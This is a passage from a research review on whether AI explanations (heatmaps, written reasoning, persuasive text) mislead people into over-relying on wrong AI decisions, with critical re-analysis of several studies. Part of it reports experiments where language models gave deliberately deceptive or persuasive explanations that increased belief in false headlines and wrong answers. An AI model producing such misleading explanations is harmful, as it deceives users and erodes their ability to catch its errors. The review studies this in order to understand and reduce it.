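Chu and colleagues also report that faulty heatmaps did not significantly lower trust. They measured trust by how close a participant's guess was to the predicted age, which this report calls reliance. The result held when the predictions were inaccurate. However, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, includes an effect in which random heatmaps pushed guesses nearly 1.5 years further from the prediction, which is over 30% of the typical distance.

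Some participants noticed that the heatmaps were wrong but used the prediction anyway. One described the heatmaps as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another thought that the system had recognised faces poorly "but the ages sound mostly correct". These people judged the prediction directly and disregarded the explanation. The heatmaps did not deter them, but this does not mean that the heatmaps persuaded them. If people had taken the heatmaps as evidence, those who saw them should have stayed closer to the prediction than those who saw the prediction alone, and there was no significant sign of this. In another group, the prediction came from "Pat", a cartoon character, with no explanation, and the average error was 8.0 years, the same as with the model's real heatmap.

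Heatmaps also gave little protection to clinicians, who have more at stake than crowdworkers and know more about the images. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that Jabbour and colleagues published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with an ordinary model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which for the biased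 models marked irrelevant features such as low bone density, some of them outside the lungs.

| AI model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73%. With the biased models, accuracy was about 2.3 points higher when clinicians saw heatmaps, but the difference was not significant. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points of additional harm to 7.2 points of benefit. Heatmaps could therefore have prevented more than half of the harm from the biased models, or none of it, but they almost certainly did not prevent all of it. This matters for regulation because the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent so that clinicians can review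 it. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what a heatmap shows before they can use it to catch an error. For example, a bright patch over the spine can warn clinicians only if they know that it marks what the model relied on.

Heatmaps may add little even when the AI is good. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not significant.

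### Irrelevant detail on a dashboard

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) reports an experiment in which uninformative material increased reliance. "Trust junk" means visualisations that have no meaningful connection to a model or its data but make people trust the model more. The researchers built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. Its only rule is that Black men fail and everyone else passes. The model is right 93.7% of the time because most people in the data passed, but predicting a pass for everyone would be right 94.8% of the time.

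The researchers asked 83 people to judge whether each of eight candidates would pass, and randomly assigned them to one of three dashboards. The simplest showed the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. The second added statistics about the model's accuracy. The fullest also had charts comparing the candidate's scores with other people's, plus profiles of three similar candidates and their real exam results. This information was all accurate but didn't reveal the rule. The charts even gave the impression that the model used grades and test scores.

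People with the fullest dashboard agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. Over-reliance was also higher, at 89.3% of errors compared with 75.3%. The average score on the trust questionnaire was 25.3 with the fullest dashboard and 16.8 with the simplest. People with the simplest dashboard rated the model's racial fairness at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in each of the other groups. Ratings of gender bias, general bias and ethics did not differ significantly. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the simplest dashboard raised a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups, but no participant worked out the rule.

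Correll and colleagues conclude that the extra detail soothed or overwhelmed people. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pictures. The fullest dashboard added charts, numbers and written profiles together, so a page of text with the same facts might have worked just as well. Some of the detail was also relevant to the participants' task, although the model didn't use it. Three similar candidates all passing is a reason to expect a pass, and the model predicted a pass for almost everyone. This evidence, rather than a general impression of thoroughness, could explain some of the additional agreement with the model. It would not explain why people trusted the model more or thought it fairer to Black candidates.

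### When a bad picture gives the system away

In other experiments, people have treated bad visual explanations as a warning. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), 60 students reviewed 40 photographs that a simulated system had labelled "cat" or "dog". One group saw highlights on telling features such as ears and snouts, another saw highlights on the background or on nondescript patches of fur, and a third saw only the labels. Within each group, the system was right 95% of the time for some students and 70% for others. The students then predicted whether the system would correctly label each of 50 new photographs. They also estimated its accuracy as a percentage.

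Students who had seen meaningless highlights predicted fewer correct labels than the other two groups. Their direct estimates of accuracy were also lower than those of students who had seen no highlights. Since the system was equally accurate for every group, the highlights must have lowered these students' opinion of it.

Differences between the two experiments could explain why this result appears to contradict what Chu and colleagues found. Telling a cat from a dog is easy, so the students did not need the system's help and could concentrate on its behaviour. Nourani and colleagues also asked them to rate every highlight, which made the bad ones hard to ignore. The researchers measured the students' opinions of the system, not their reliance on it. The students underestimated both a system that was right 95% of the time and one that was right 70% of the time. In a harder task, such indiscriminate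 scepticism could lead to under-reliance.

Highlights on ears and snouts did not make students overestimate the system, even when it was right only 70% of the time and some highlights accompanied wrong labels. This is some evidence that plausible highlights on wrong decisions do not always mislead people, at least when they can see for themselves that the decision is wrong.

Visual explanations may be more useful for checking individual answers if they show where each answer came from. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) presents CoExVQA, a system that answers questions about scanned documents. It first produces a heatmap of passages that seem relevant to the question, then draws a box around the place where it predicts the answer is, and finally reads only what is inside the box. A user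 who sees the box around the wrong line of an invoice knows that the answer cannot have come from the right one, which an ordinary heatmap does not guarantee.

The researchers tested the explanations on 17 people, most of them students. In the first part, participants judged six answers, four right and two wrong. They accepted right answers 88% of the time and identified wrong ones 91% of the time (about 31 of 34 judgments). These are good results, but the study had no comparison group without explanations. Participants could read the documents, so they might have caught many of the errors on their own.

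In the second part, participants answered six more questions themselves, using the document and the explanations but without seeing the system's answer. They succeeded 88% of the time when the system had been right and 15% when it had been wrong. Indrehus and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations do not create false confidence, and participants were indeed less confident when the system had been wrong, at 3.35 on a seven-point scale compared with 6.4 when it had been right. But bad boxes like the one in the chocolate experiments may also have lowered the success rate, if people concentrated on the wrong part of the page and missed an answer elsewhere. No group searched the same pages unaided, so it is impossible to tell whether the boxes caused the failures or those questions were harder.

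## Flawed written reasoning

A visual explanation shows where the supposed evidence is. A text explanation also makes claims about that evidence and may draw a conclusion from them, so it can go wrong in more ways. The table illustrates four of these ways with patient B, whose left lung base is partly collapsed. The AI decision is "pneumonia", but the patient does not have pneumonia.

| Flaw | Example | What a reader needs in order to notice it |
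|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "The left lung is clear. The hazy density at the left base indicates pneumonia." | Only the text |
| False fact | "There is hazy density at the right base." | The X-ray |
| Invalid inference | "Pneumonia causes hazy density. There is hazy density at the left base, so this must be pneumonia." | The idea that something else could cause the density |
| Omitted step | "There is hazy density at the left base. The diagnosis is pneumonia." | Knowledge of what is missing, here a check for other causes |

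Invalid inferences and omitted steps can be hard to tell apart, because adding a suitable premise makes almost any argument valid. The difference depends on whether the added premise is true. Patient A has pneumonia and no collapsed lung, so a doctor could complete the last explanation in the table with "and nothing else accounts for it". That premise is false for patient B, so the diagnosis has no support.

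### Which flaws people notice

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how 800 American crowdworkers responded to reasoning that contained contradictions, omissions or made-up facts (hallucinations). Each person saw one photograph with a short description of an everyday situation, followed by a chain of reasoning and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. A verdict counted as "correct" if it matched the majority view in the collection the scenarios came from.

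The language model GPT-4 wrote the sound chains, and the researchers checked all of them. To create a flawed version, they first used a model to find sentences that the verdict depended on, then altered the chain in one of three ways:

- For an omission, they removed one of these sentences and smoothed over the gap.
- For a contradiction, they rewrote the sentence to deny its main claim, so that it clashed with an earlier step.
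- For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that was in neither the photograph nor the description.

Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments without human review. About 100 people saw each combination of verdict and chain.

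| Verdict | Reasoning | Reported an error (%) | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Sound | 4 | 5.86 | 4.45 |
| Correct | Omission | 31 | 5.15 | 3.72 |
| Correct | Contradiction | 55 | 4.62 | 3.10 |
| Correct | Hallucination | 51 | 4.68 | 3.02 |
| Incorrect | Sound | 27 | 2.54 | 1.97 |
| Incorrect | Omission | 48 | 2.81 | 1.98 |
| Incorrect | Contradiction | 82 | 2.45 | 1.55 |
| Incorrect | Hallucination | 78 | 2.07 | 1.43 |

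Park and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allowed for some scenarios being harder than others. Compared with sound chains, contradictions multiplied the odds that people reported an error by about 13, hallucinations by about 12 and omissions by about 4 (log-odds coefficients of 2.59, 2.47 and 1.33). If 10% of people reported an error in a sound chain, about 60% would report one in a chain with a contradiction and about 30% in a chain with an omission.

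Contradictions may also change how much people rely on AI answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which text explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while inconsistencies made them rely less on the wrong ones.

Omissions are also hard for AI models to catch, because an omission leaves no faulty sentence to point to. When Park and colleagues asked six models the same question as the participants, the models caught 30–68% of omissions and 70–94% of contradictions. In a separate test, a model caught 31% of omissions when the instructions only mentioned errors in general and 79% when they defined the three flaws, with no increase in false alarms. Models therefore seem to miss omissions partly because general instructions don't make clear that a gap counts as an error.

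Some participants may have noticed the missing step but considered it too obvious to state, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. That would be reasonable if the missing premise was true, so the low detection rate for omissions does not show that participants were careless. But omissions were also the most common flaw the researchers found in the six models' own explanations, and a reader who habitually fills such gaps will sometimes supply a false premise.

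### Agreement with the verdict

People who agreed more with the verdict were less likely to report an error. The correlation was −0.29, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Trust was strongly correlated with agreement (0.82) and negatively correlated with error reports (−0.45). Park and colleagues originally took this as a sign that people who like a verdict examine the reasoning less.

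There are at least two other explanations. Finding an error may make people agree less, and people who dislike a verdict may call the reasoning faulty without having found a fault. The results for sound reasoning suggest that the second happens, since 27% of people reported an error when the verdict was incorrect, compared with 4% when it was correct.

These false alarms change how the table reads. Error reports were more common with incorrect verdicts for every kind of chain, including the sound ones. Subtracting the reports for sound chains leaves the following differences, in percentage points:

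| Verdict | Omission | Contradiction | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 27 | 51 | 47 |
| Incorrect | 21 | 55 | 51 |

By this measure, people distinguished flawed from sound reasoning about equally well whether the verdict was correct or not. An incorrect verdict mainly made them readier to object. (Some of the 27% may have had a point, though, because an argument for an unpopular moral verdict probably contains a step that many people would dispute.)

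In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues accept that they have not shown that agreement reduces attention. They now claim only that people who miss a flaw keep relying on the system as if there were none. Among participants who saw flawed reasoning, trust averaged 1.99 for those who reported an error and 3.12 for those who did not, compared with 3.23 for sound reasoning.

Of the people shown a written explanation with an omission, 27.5% both missed the omission and rated their agreement or trust at least 5. The figure was 14.5% for contradictions and 13% for hallucinations. The appendix gives higher figures for omissions, 42% with correct verdicts and 35% with incorrect ones, without explaining the discrepancy. All these people had just answered a direct question about errors, so users of a real system, who get no such prompt, would probably miss more.

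### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also had GPT-4 reword the chains in three tones without changing their content. The confident version used expressions such as "definitely" and "it is evident that", the neutral version "likely" and "suggests", and the cautious version "might" and "possibly".

| Tone | Reported an error (%) | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50.4 | 3.70 | 2.56 |
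| Neutral | 47.0 | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5 | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, after adjusting for differences between scenarios (coefficient −0.49). Tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust.

Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording suppresses error detection, but their percentages seem to include people who saw sound reasoning. The percentages average 46%, close to the 47% average for all eight combinations in the earlier table and well below the 57.5% average for the six with a flaw. Confident wording may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct reports. If so, it made people less inclined to object without necessarily making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad. Still, the researchers report that the effect was largest for omissions, so missed flaws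 probably account for some of it.

In a smaller experiment reported in *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people a language model's reasoning while they judged factual claims. Here expressions of certainty did increase trust, as did correct reasoning, and both made people more confident in their decisions. Expressions of certainty may matter more for facts than for everyday moral questions, on which most people already have a view.

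Good writing can have a similar effect to confident writing. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of several chatbots and prompting methods, reports that evaluators recognised fewer errors as the answers became more fluent and plausible. The result does not isolate the effect of fluency, because a chatbot that writes better may also make subtler mistakes. To separate the two, researchers would have to put the same mistake into a polished and a clumsy version of the same answer.

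### Reasons for believing a false headline

Unlike the moral-judgment experiment, the MIT Media Lab experiment in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) included a group that saw the verdict without any reasoning. In it, 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, an AI system gave its own view, and participants could revise their rating.

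Some participants saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false". Others also saw a reason, which GPT-3, an older language model, had written. Both groups received a mixture of honest and deceptive feedback. "Deceptive" here means that the AI called a true headline false or a false one true. (An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), has 1,192 participants. The additional people seem to be those who judged trivia instead of headlines.)

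| Effect of deceptive feedback on belief, in points | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further change with an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanations made the deception significantly more effective, but the label accounted for about 70% of the total effect on both kinds of headline.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They suggest that deceptive explanations, like fake news, may benefit from novelty and emotional content. A simpler possibility is that ratings could move further toward the wrong answer than toward the correct one. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one. If most people's initial ratings leaned toward the correct answer, deceptive explanations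 would produce larger changes even if they were no more convincing.

The researchers also examined whether the explanations were logically valid, meaning that if the explanation were true, the label would have to be true. For example, suppose the false headline "City bans bicycles downtown", invented here for illustration, is labeled true. The explanation "This is true because the council has outlawed cycling on every downtown street" is valid, although its premise is false. "This is true because the city has had many bicycle accidents" is invalid, even if the accidents happened.

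For false headlines, belief was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid (p = .02). Danry and colleagues conclude that people can notice when a reason does not support a claim, and they recommend teaching logical reasoning as a defence. Three things make this result less secure than it looks:

- Each of the 28 headlines had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations came with different headlines. Some false headlines may simply have been harder to believe.
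- For true headlines, a deceptive explanation argues that the headline is false. If invalid explanations were less persuasive, people should have believed these headlines more. The estimate went the other way, by 0.31 points, although it was not significant (p = .13).
- A summary of the research, MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), describes the invalid explanations as unrelated to the headline. Irrelevance is easier to spot than a subtle error in reasoning.

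Participants who considered themselves more knowledgeable about the topic were not protected either, and believed false headlines more after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a reason. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a detailed explanation may have made some of them feel knowledgeable.

### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

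*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studied how deliberately persuasive explanations of wrong answers affect trust. The 205 participants each saw 40 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. The answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for 30. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and chose the main reason for their rating.

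The paper reports that people trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations (4.53) almost as much as right answers (4.59). This comparison covers only the ratings that people said they had based on the explanation, about 65% of the total. The other results are less uniform.

| Ratings included | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.38 | 4.75 |
| Based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
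| Based on the person's own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Medium questions | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Hard questions | 4.72 | 4.52 |

Selecting ratings by their stated reason is likely to make average trust in right and wrong answers more alike, because a person who recognises a wrong answer has good reason to cite their own knowledge, which removes their rating from the comparison. Across all the ratings, people trusted right answers more, but only by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale.

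On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly but significantly more than right ones. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and medicine (5.10 compared with 4.76). The result for hard questions is worrying because people are most likely to want an AI's help with questions they find hard. However, the explanations may not be the only cause. Exam writers make wrong options look attractive, and on a hard question the right option may look less attractive.

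It is also unclear how much the persuasive style contributed. Fan and colleagues define the explanations of right answers as having no persuasive framing, but elsewhere they write that both kinds of explanation used the same template. If the right answers had plain explanations, the persuasive style may have made up for some of the trust that wrong answers would otherwise have lost. If both had the same style, the experiment shows that people had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, but not that persuasion was the cause. Showing one group the answers without explanations would have helped to settle this, but the experiment had no such group.

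### Do people trust the explanation or the answer?

Fan and colleagues conclude that most people base their trust on the explanation, not on the facts or on the AI system. Put more simply, people trust the explanation, not the answer. That claim depends on three premises:

1. The explanation affects trust more than the answer does.
2. Trust stays about the same when the answer is wrong.
3. People could have judged the answer for themselves but went by the explanation instead.

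Experiments that vary the answer and the explanation separately suggest that the answer matters more for trust. In the study by Park and colleagues, changing the verdict from correct to incorrect while keeping the reasoning sound reduced trust by 2.48 points. Adding a flaw to the reasoning for a correct verdict reduced it by at most 1.43 points. In the headline experiment, the label had a larger effect than the explanation. The main evidence that explanations matter more is what participants said about their own reasons, and people are not always right about why they trust something.

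Trust stayed about the same for wrong answers on medium and hard questions but fell by 1.29 points on easy ones, so people took the answer into account when they could recognise an error.

The most important of the three issues is whether people could have judged the answers. Someone who cannot assess an answer has only the explanation and their opinion of the system to go on, so relying on the explanation does not mean they are ignoring the answer. Fan and colleagues' participants took about 45 minutes to complete 40 questions and several questionnaires, which left roughly a minute for each question. Few could have worked out an unfamiliar answer in that time. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* went further and used problems chosen so that participants could not solve them independently. This isolates the influence of an explanation well, but it cannot show how people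 weigh an explanation against their own judgment.

An earlier experiment, *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024), covers the opposite case, in which anyone could check the answer. It tested systems that answered questions about images and explained their answers. The researchers gave the systems images in colour and in greyscale, then selected questions that a system answered correctly in colour and incorrectly in greyscale. The 160 participants always saw the colour version and did not know that the systems had seen some images in greyscale. Half saw the answers with explanations, and half saw only the answers.

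In one example, a system had to say which season a photograph showed. Given the colour image, it answered "summer" and mentioned the green grass. Given the greyscale image, it answered "fall" because "the trees are green and the grass is dry". The greyscale image contained no green, so the system must have guessed the colour because trees are usually green.

Sieker and colleagues found that when the systems answered wrongly, people who saw explanations rated all of the systems' abilities higher, including the ability to recognise colours. The researchers had hoped that explanations would help people find the defect. Average ratings of overall competence ranged from 1.60 to 1.91 out of 5 without explanations and from 1.88 to 2.21 with them.

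The explanations made the systems look slightly more capable, but ratings stayed very low because participants could see that the answers were wrong. Some of the increase may have been reasonable, since an explanation that correctly describes the shapes in an image is evidence that the system can recognise shapes. The higher ratings for colour are the clearest mistake, although participants had no obvious way to know that a correct mention of green was a guess.

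These systems were much weaker than current ones, whose errors are often harder to see, so later experiments such as Fan and colleagues' are more relevant to present use. Together, the results support the claim that people rely more on the explanation when they are less able to judge the answer, which is more limited than the original claim.

Even a hunch may limit an explanation's influence. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Some saw an AI's prediction with a "bogus" explanation (plausible but unfaithful). Participants tended to keep to their own intuition, and fewer people followed the AI when it gave a bogus explanation than when it gave none. So a poor explanation can reduce reliance on an answer that people cannot verify, at least when they have an intuition about it and little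 to lose.

### Stated trust and behaviour

In the experiments by Fan, Park, Sieker and their colleagues, people rated an AI system but did not have to use it to make a decision. Agreeing with an AI's moral verdict is close to relying on it, but a person may agree because they already held the same view. Danry and colleagues avoided this problem by recording beliefs before and after the AI's feedback, but their participants lost nothing by believing a false headline.

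The headline experiment partly tests whether stated trust tracks behaviour. Participants with higher scores on a trust questionnaire had followed deceptive labels more, but their scores did not predict how much the explanations influenced them beyond the labels. The questionnaire could therefore identify people who went along with the AI, but not those especially likely to be misled by its reasoning. Because participants completed it at the end, their scores may also reflect how convincing they had found the feedback.

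Ratings can also fail to reflect how good an explanation is. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites an earlier study in which people saw one explanation at a time and rated unfaithful ones as no less trustworthy than genuine ones. This is unsurprising because a reader usually cannot tell from the text alone what drove the model's decision.

People's own accounts suggest that they respond to mistakes they find. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, collected accounts from 192 participants and found that after hallucinations they adjusted their trust according to the stakes, their expertise and their previous experience, rather than distrusting language models altogether. In a study of software testing, *Understanding on the Edge* (2026), participants reported that even small factual errors in an explanation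 quickly undermined their confidence.

Users have those reactions only if they notice the error. One participant in the software study said the explanations "helped me a lot" with domain-specific errors they had not been aware of. Explanations are especially useful to users who do not know the domain, but these users are also less able to tell when an explanation is wrong.

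## Picture and text together: which misleads more, and whether they compound

Many AI systems can show a heatmap and a written reason side by side. If the AI's decision is wrong, the user then sees two apparent grounds for accepting it. In the strongest version of double misdirection, each makes the other more convincing, so together they do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Statisticians call this an interaction, and a suitable experiment can measure it.

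### How to measure compounding

Let A be the share of wrong AI decisions that people accept, which is the over-reliance rate. The experiment has to measure A in four conditions: the decision alone, the decision with a picture, the decision with a text, and the decision with both. When there is no text, adding the picture changes A by A(picture) − A(neither). When the text is already there, adding the picture changes A by A(both) − A(text). Subtracting the first change from the second gives the interaction:

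interaction = A(both) − A(picture) − A(text) + A(neither)

The two explanations compound only if their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects (an interaction above zero). In an invented example, people accept 30% of wrong AI decisions shown without an explanation, 40% with a picture and 45% with a text. The picture adds 10 percentage points and the text adds 15, so the two compound only if people accept more than 55% with both.

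| A(both) | Interaction, in percentage points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +15 | The explanations compound |
| 55% | 0 | Their effects add up |
| 46% | −9 | Their effects overlap |
| 38% | −17 | Each explanation reduces the harm from the other |

In the second and third rows, people do worse with both explanations than with either one alone, even though the effects don't compound. So people making the most mistakes when they see both isn't enough to show that the effects compound.

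Interactions are also hard to detect. Finding one takes roughly four times as many participants as finding an average effect of text of the same size, because the random errors in all four rates count in full, whereas averaging halves them. A also cannot exceed 100%, so if people accept 95% of wrong decisions with text alone, a picture can add at most 5 points, however persuasive it is. Researchers can partly allow for this by using log-odds, a scale on which a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%.

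### Highlights and written reasons in a tutoring task

Chen and colleagues, whose paper is the source of the phrase "double misdirection", ran an experiment with all four conditions. It can serve as a partial test of the claim, though they did not present it as one. The 95 participants were 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online. Each read comments that tutors had written to a student who had just solved a maths problem, and judged whether the praise was effective. Effective praise is specific and credits the student's effort, so "good job" does not qualify.

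GPT-4 labelled each comment as effective praise or not, gave a written reason, and highlighted the phrases that supposedly met the standard. Participants first completed a short training module on effective praise. They then judged 20 comments without AI and 20 in each of the four AI conditions, where 16 of the 20 labels were right and four were wrong. The table shows how often participants misjudged the comments with wrong labels.

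| What participants saw | Online participants (%) | Tutors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Comment only, no AI | 53.6 | 51.6 |
| AI label | 75.5 | 66.0 |
| AI label and highlights | 79.2 | 65.4 |
| AI label and written reason | 79.7 | 75.0 |
| AI label, highlights and written reason | 83.9 | 71.8 |

Among online participants, the interaction is 83.9 − 79.2 − 79.7 + 75.5 = 0.5 percentage points. Among tutors, it is 71.8 − 65.4 − 75.0 + 66.0 = −2.6 points. There is little sign of compounding in either group, and the combined test found no significant interaction (p = .793). Converting the averages to log-odds gives interactions of +0.07 and −0.14 respectively, so the 100% limit probably doesn't obscure a large effect.

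The experiment cannot rule out a moderate compounding effect. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −9 to +7 points for the two groups together. That range includes an effect as large as that of the written reasons themselves, which raised over-reliance by only about 6 points on average.

The written reasons had a significant effect on over-reliance (p = .004), while the highlights raised it by about 1 point, which was not significant (p = .482). This seems to contradict the claim earlier in the same paper that misleading visual cues often persuade people more than errors in text. But the contrast is weaker than the p-values suggest, because online participants followed wrong labels almost equally often with a reason alone (79.7%) and with highlights alone (79.2%). Nearly all the difference came from the tutors, and Chen and colleagues report no direct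 test of reasons against highlights.

Written reasons also reduced under-reliance, by about 3 points (p = .004), so people were more likely to accept the AI's label whether it was right or wrong. Because four fifths of the labels were right, the small gain on those slightly outweighed the larger loss on the wrong ones, but the net change in accuracy was not significant.

The experiment has four limits as a test of double misdirection:

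- **The highlights were on text.** A highlighted phrase in a short comment is very different from a heatmap on an X-ray. Without AI, participants took about seven seconds per comment, so they could easily read all of it. Highlights had little chance to cut a search short, as the misplaced boxes did in the chocolate-factory experiment.
- **There may have been little to highlight.** Three of the four wrong labels in each condition called good praise ineffective. The highlights marked phrases that met the standard, and a system that finds a comment ineffective may mark few phrases or none.
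- **There were few wrong labels.** With only four per condition, a participant's over-reliance rate could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. This makes the estimates noisy.
- **The researchers did not vary the errors in the explanations.** A reason for a wrong label argues for a wrong conclusion, but it may describe the comment accurately. The experiment therefore tests whether two explanations of a wrong decision compound, which is not quite the same as whether two false explanations do.

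The time participants spent suggests why the explanations might not have compounded. Tutors took an average of 5.9 seconds per comment with the label alone, 11.1 with highlights, 10.3 with a written reason, and 11.9 with both. The pattern was similar online. A second explanation therefore added little time. Some participants may have used only one of the two, in which case the other could not have influenced them. The highlights and the reason may also have pointed to the same phrases, making the second quick to take in.

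### Heatmaps and text on chest X-rays

Kayser and colleagues used the same four conditions in their chest X-ray study and randomised the order for each participant. The 85 participants had all passed a screening quiz but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present.

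In each condition, participants saw 20 X-rays and the AI was right 70% of the time, so about six of its findings were wrong. The researchers led participants to believe that each condition used a different AI system, so that an opinion formed with heatmaps, for example, wouldn't carry over to text explanations. They also doubled the payment for the most accurate fifth of participants.

#### How the radiologists scored the explanations

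The radiologists scored explanations differently depending on whether they thought the AI was right. If they thought it was right, they rated how correctly the explanation accounted for the finding; if they thought it was wrong, they rated how correctly the explanation pointed out features that would be relevant to that finding. For example, patient B has a partly collapsed lung but no pneumonia. A heatmap on the hazy left base could score well, since haze is relevant to pneumonia, but a heatmap on the healthy right lung would score badly.

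The radiologists scored the heatmap and the text separately, then scored them together as a joint explanation. The analysis of the combined condition uses the joint score, so a low score can mean that the heatmap, the text, or both were poor.

#### The regression

Kayser and colleagues analysed the answers with a regression that predicts the log-odds of a correct answer. In words, the model is:

log-odds of a correct answer = constant + AI correctness + explanation type + (type × AI correctness) + (type × explanation score) + (type × explanation score × AI correctness) + participant + image

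A multiplication sign means that the effect of one factor can depend on another. The longest of these terms is the most important. It allows a good explanation to help when the AI is right and do harm when the AI is wrong, and the size of this effect to differ between heatmaps and text. The explanation score has no term of its own because scores are not comparable across types. A text makes more specific claims than a heatmap, so it can be right or wrong about more things.

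The last two terms adjust for participants' skill and the images' difficulty. Images varied much more than participants (variances of 0.295 and 0.059). The full model fitted the answers significantly better than a simple one that ignored the explanations (p = .005). The figures below are differences between the model's predictions, in percentage points.

#### When the AI was wrong

Clinicians' accuracy differed by 6.2 points between text alone and a heatmap alone. They were 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heatmap together (p < .05). Adding a heatmap to the text therefore led clinicians to accept fewer wrong findings, rather than compounding the text's misleading effect.

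These two differences also limit how far the explanations could have compounded. Clinicians accepted 1.1 points fewer wrong findings with both explanations than with the heatmap alone. By the formula, the interaction could be above zero only if text alone had reduced acceptance of wrong findings by more than 1.1 points compared with no explanation. That would be hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that text leads to over-reliance.

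Text was particularly misleading when its content was comparatively correct. Clinicians were then 10.1 points more likely to agree with a wrong finding than when they saw no explanation (p < .05). For patient B, such a text would accurately describe the haze at the left base and attribute it to pneumonia.

Clinicians also agreed with the AI more often overall when they saw text alone, 67.3% of the time compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. This helped them when the AI was right but the explanation was comparatively poor. They were then 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heatmap, and 5.7 points more accurate than with both.

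#### When explanation quality matched the decision

The researchers then grouped the cases by whether the explanation's score matched the AI's correctness. A case matched if the AI's finding was right and its explanation scored above the median, or if the finding was wrong and the explanation scored below the median. In matched cases, people who trust good explanations and distrust poor ones will reach the right answer.

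| What clinicians saw, in matched cases | Predicted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| AI finding alone | 77.3 |
| Finding and text | 76.5 |
| Finding and heatmap | 79.1 |
| Finding, heatmap and text | 83.6 |

The paper gives the figure for text, and the others can be calculated from the differences it reports. The combination was 6.3 points better than no explanation, 7.1 points better than text alone and 4.5 points better than a heatmap alone. All three differences were significant.

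Applying the interaction formula to accuracy gives 83.6 − 79.1 − 76.5 + 77.3 = +5.3 points, so on these figures the two explanations compound in a helpful direction. Text alone made clinicians slightly less accurate, a heatmap alone made them slightly more accurate, and the two together made them clearly more accurate. Kayser and colleagues don't report a test of this interaction. The comparison is also imperfect because they divided good from poor explanations separately for each type, so the four conditions don't cover exactly the same images.

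Double misdirection in the strict sense, where the decision, the heatmap and the text are all wrong, belongs among the matched cases. The joint explanation should score poorly in these cases, and a poor explanation can expose the error. The good result for the combination suggests that clinicians often used such explanations as a warning. But the 6.3-point gain also includes correct findings with good explanations, so it doesn't show how much the warning contributed.

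#### When explanation quality did not match the decision

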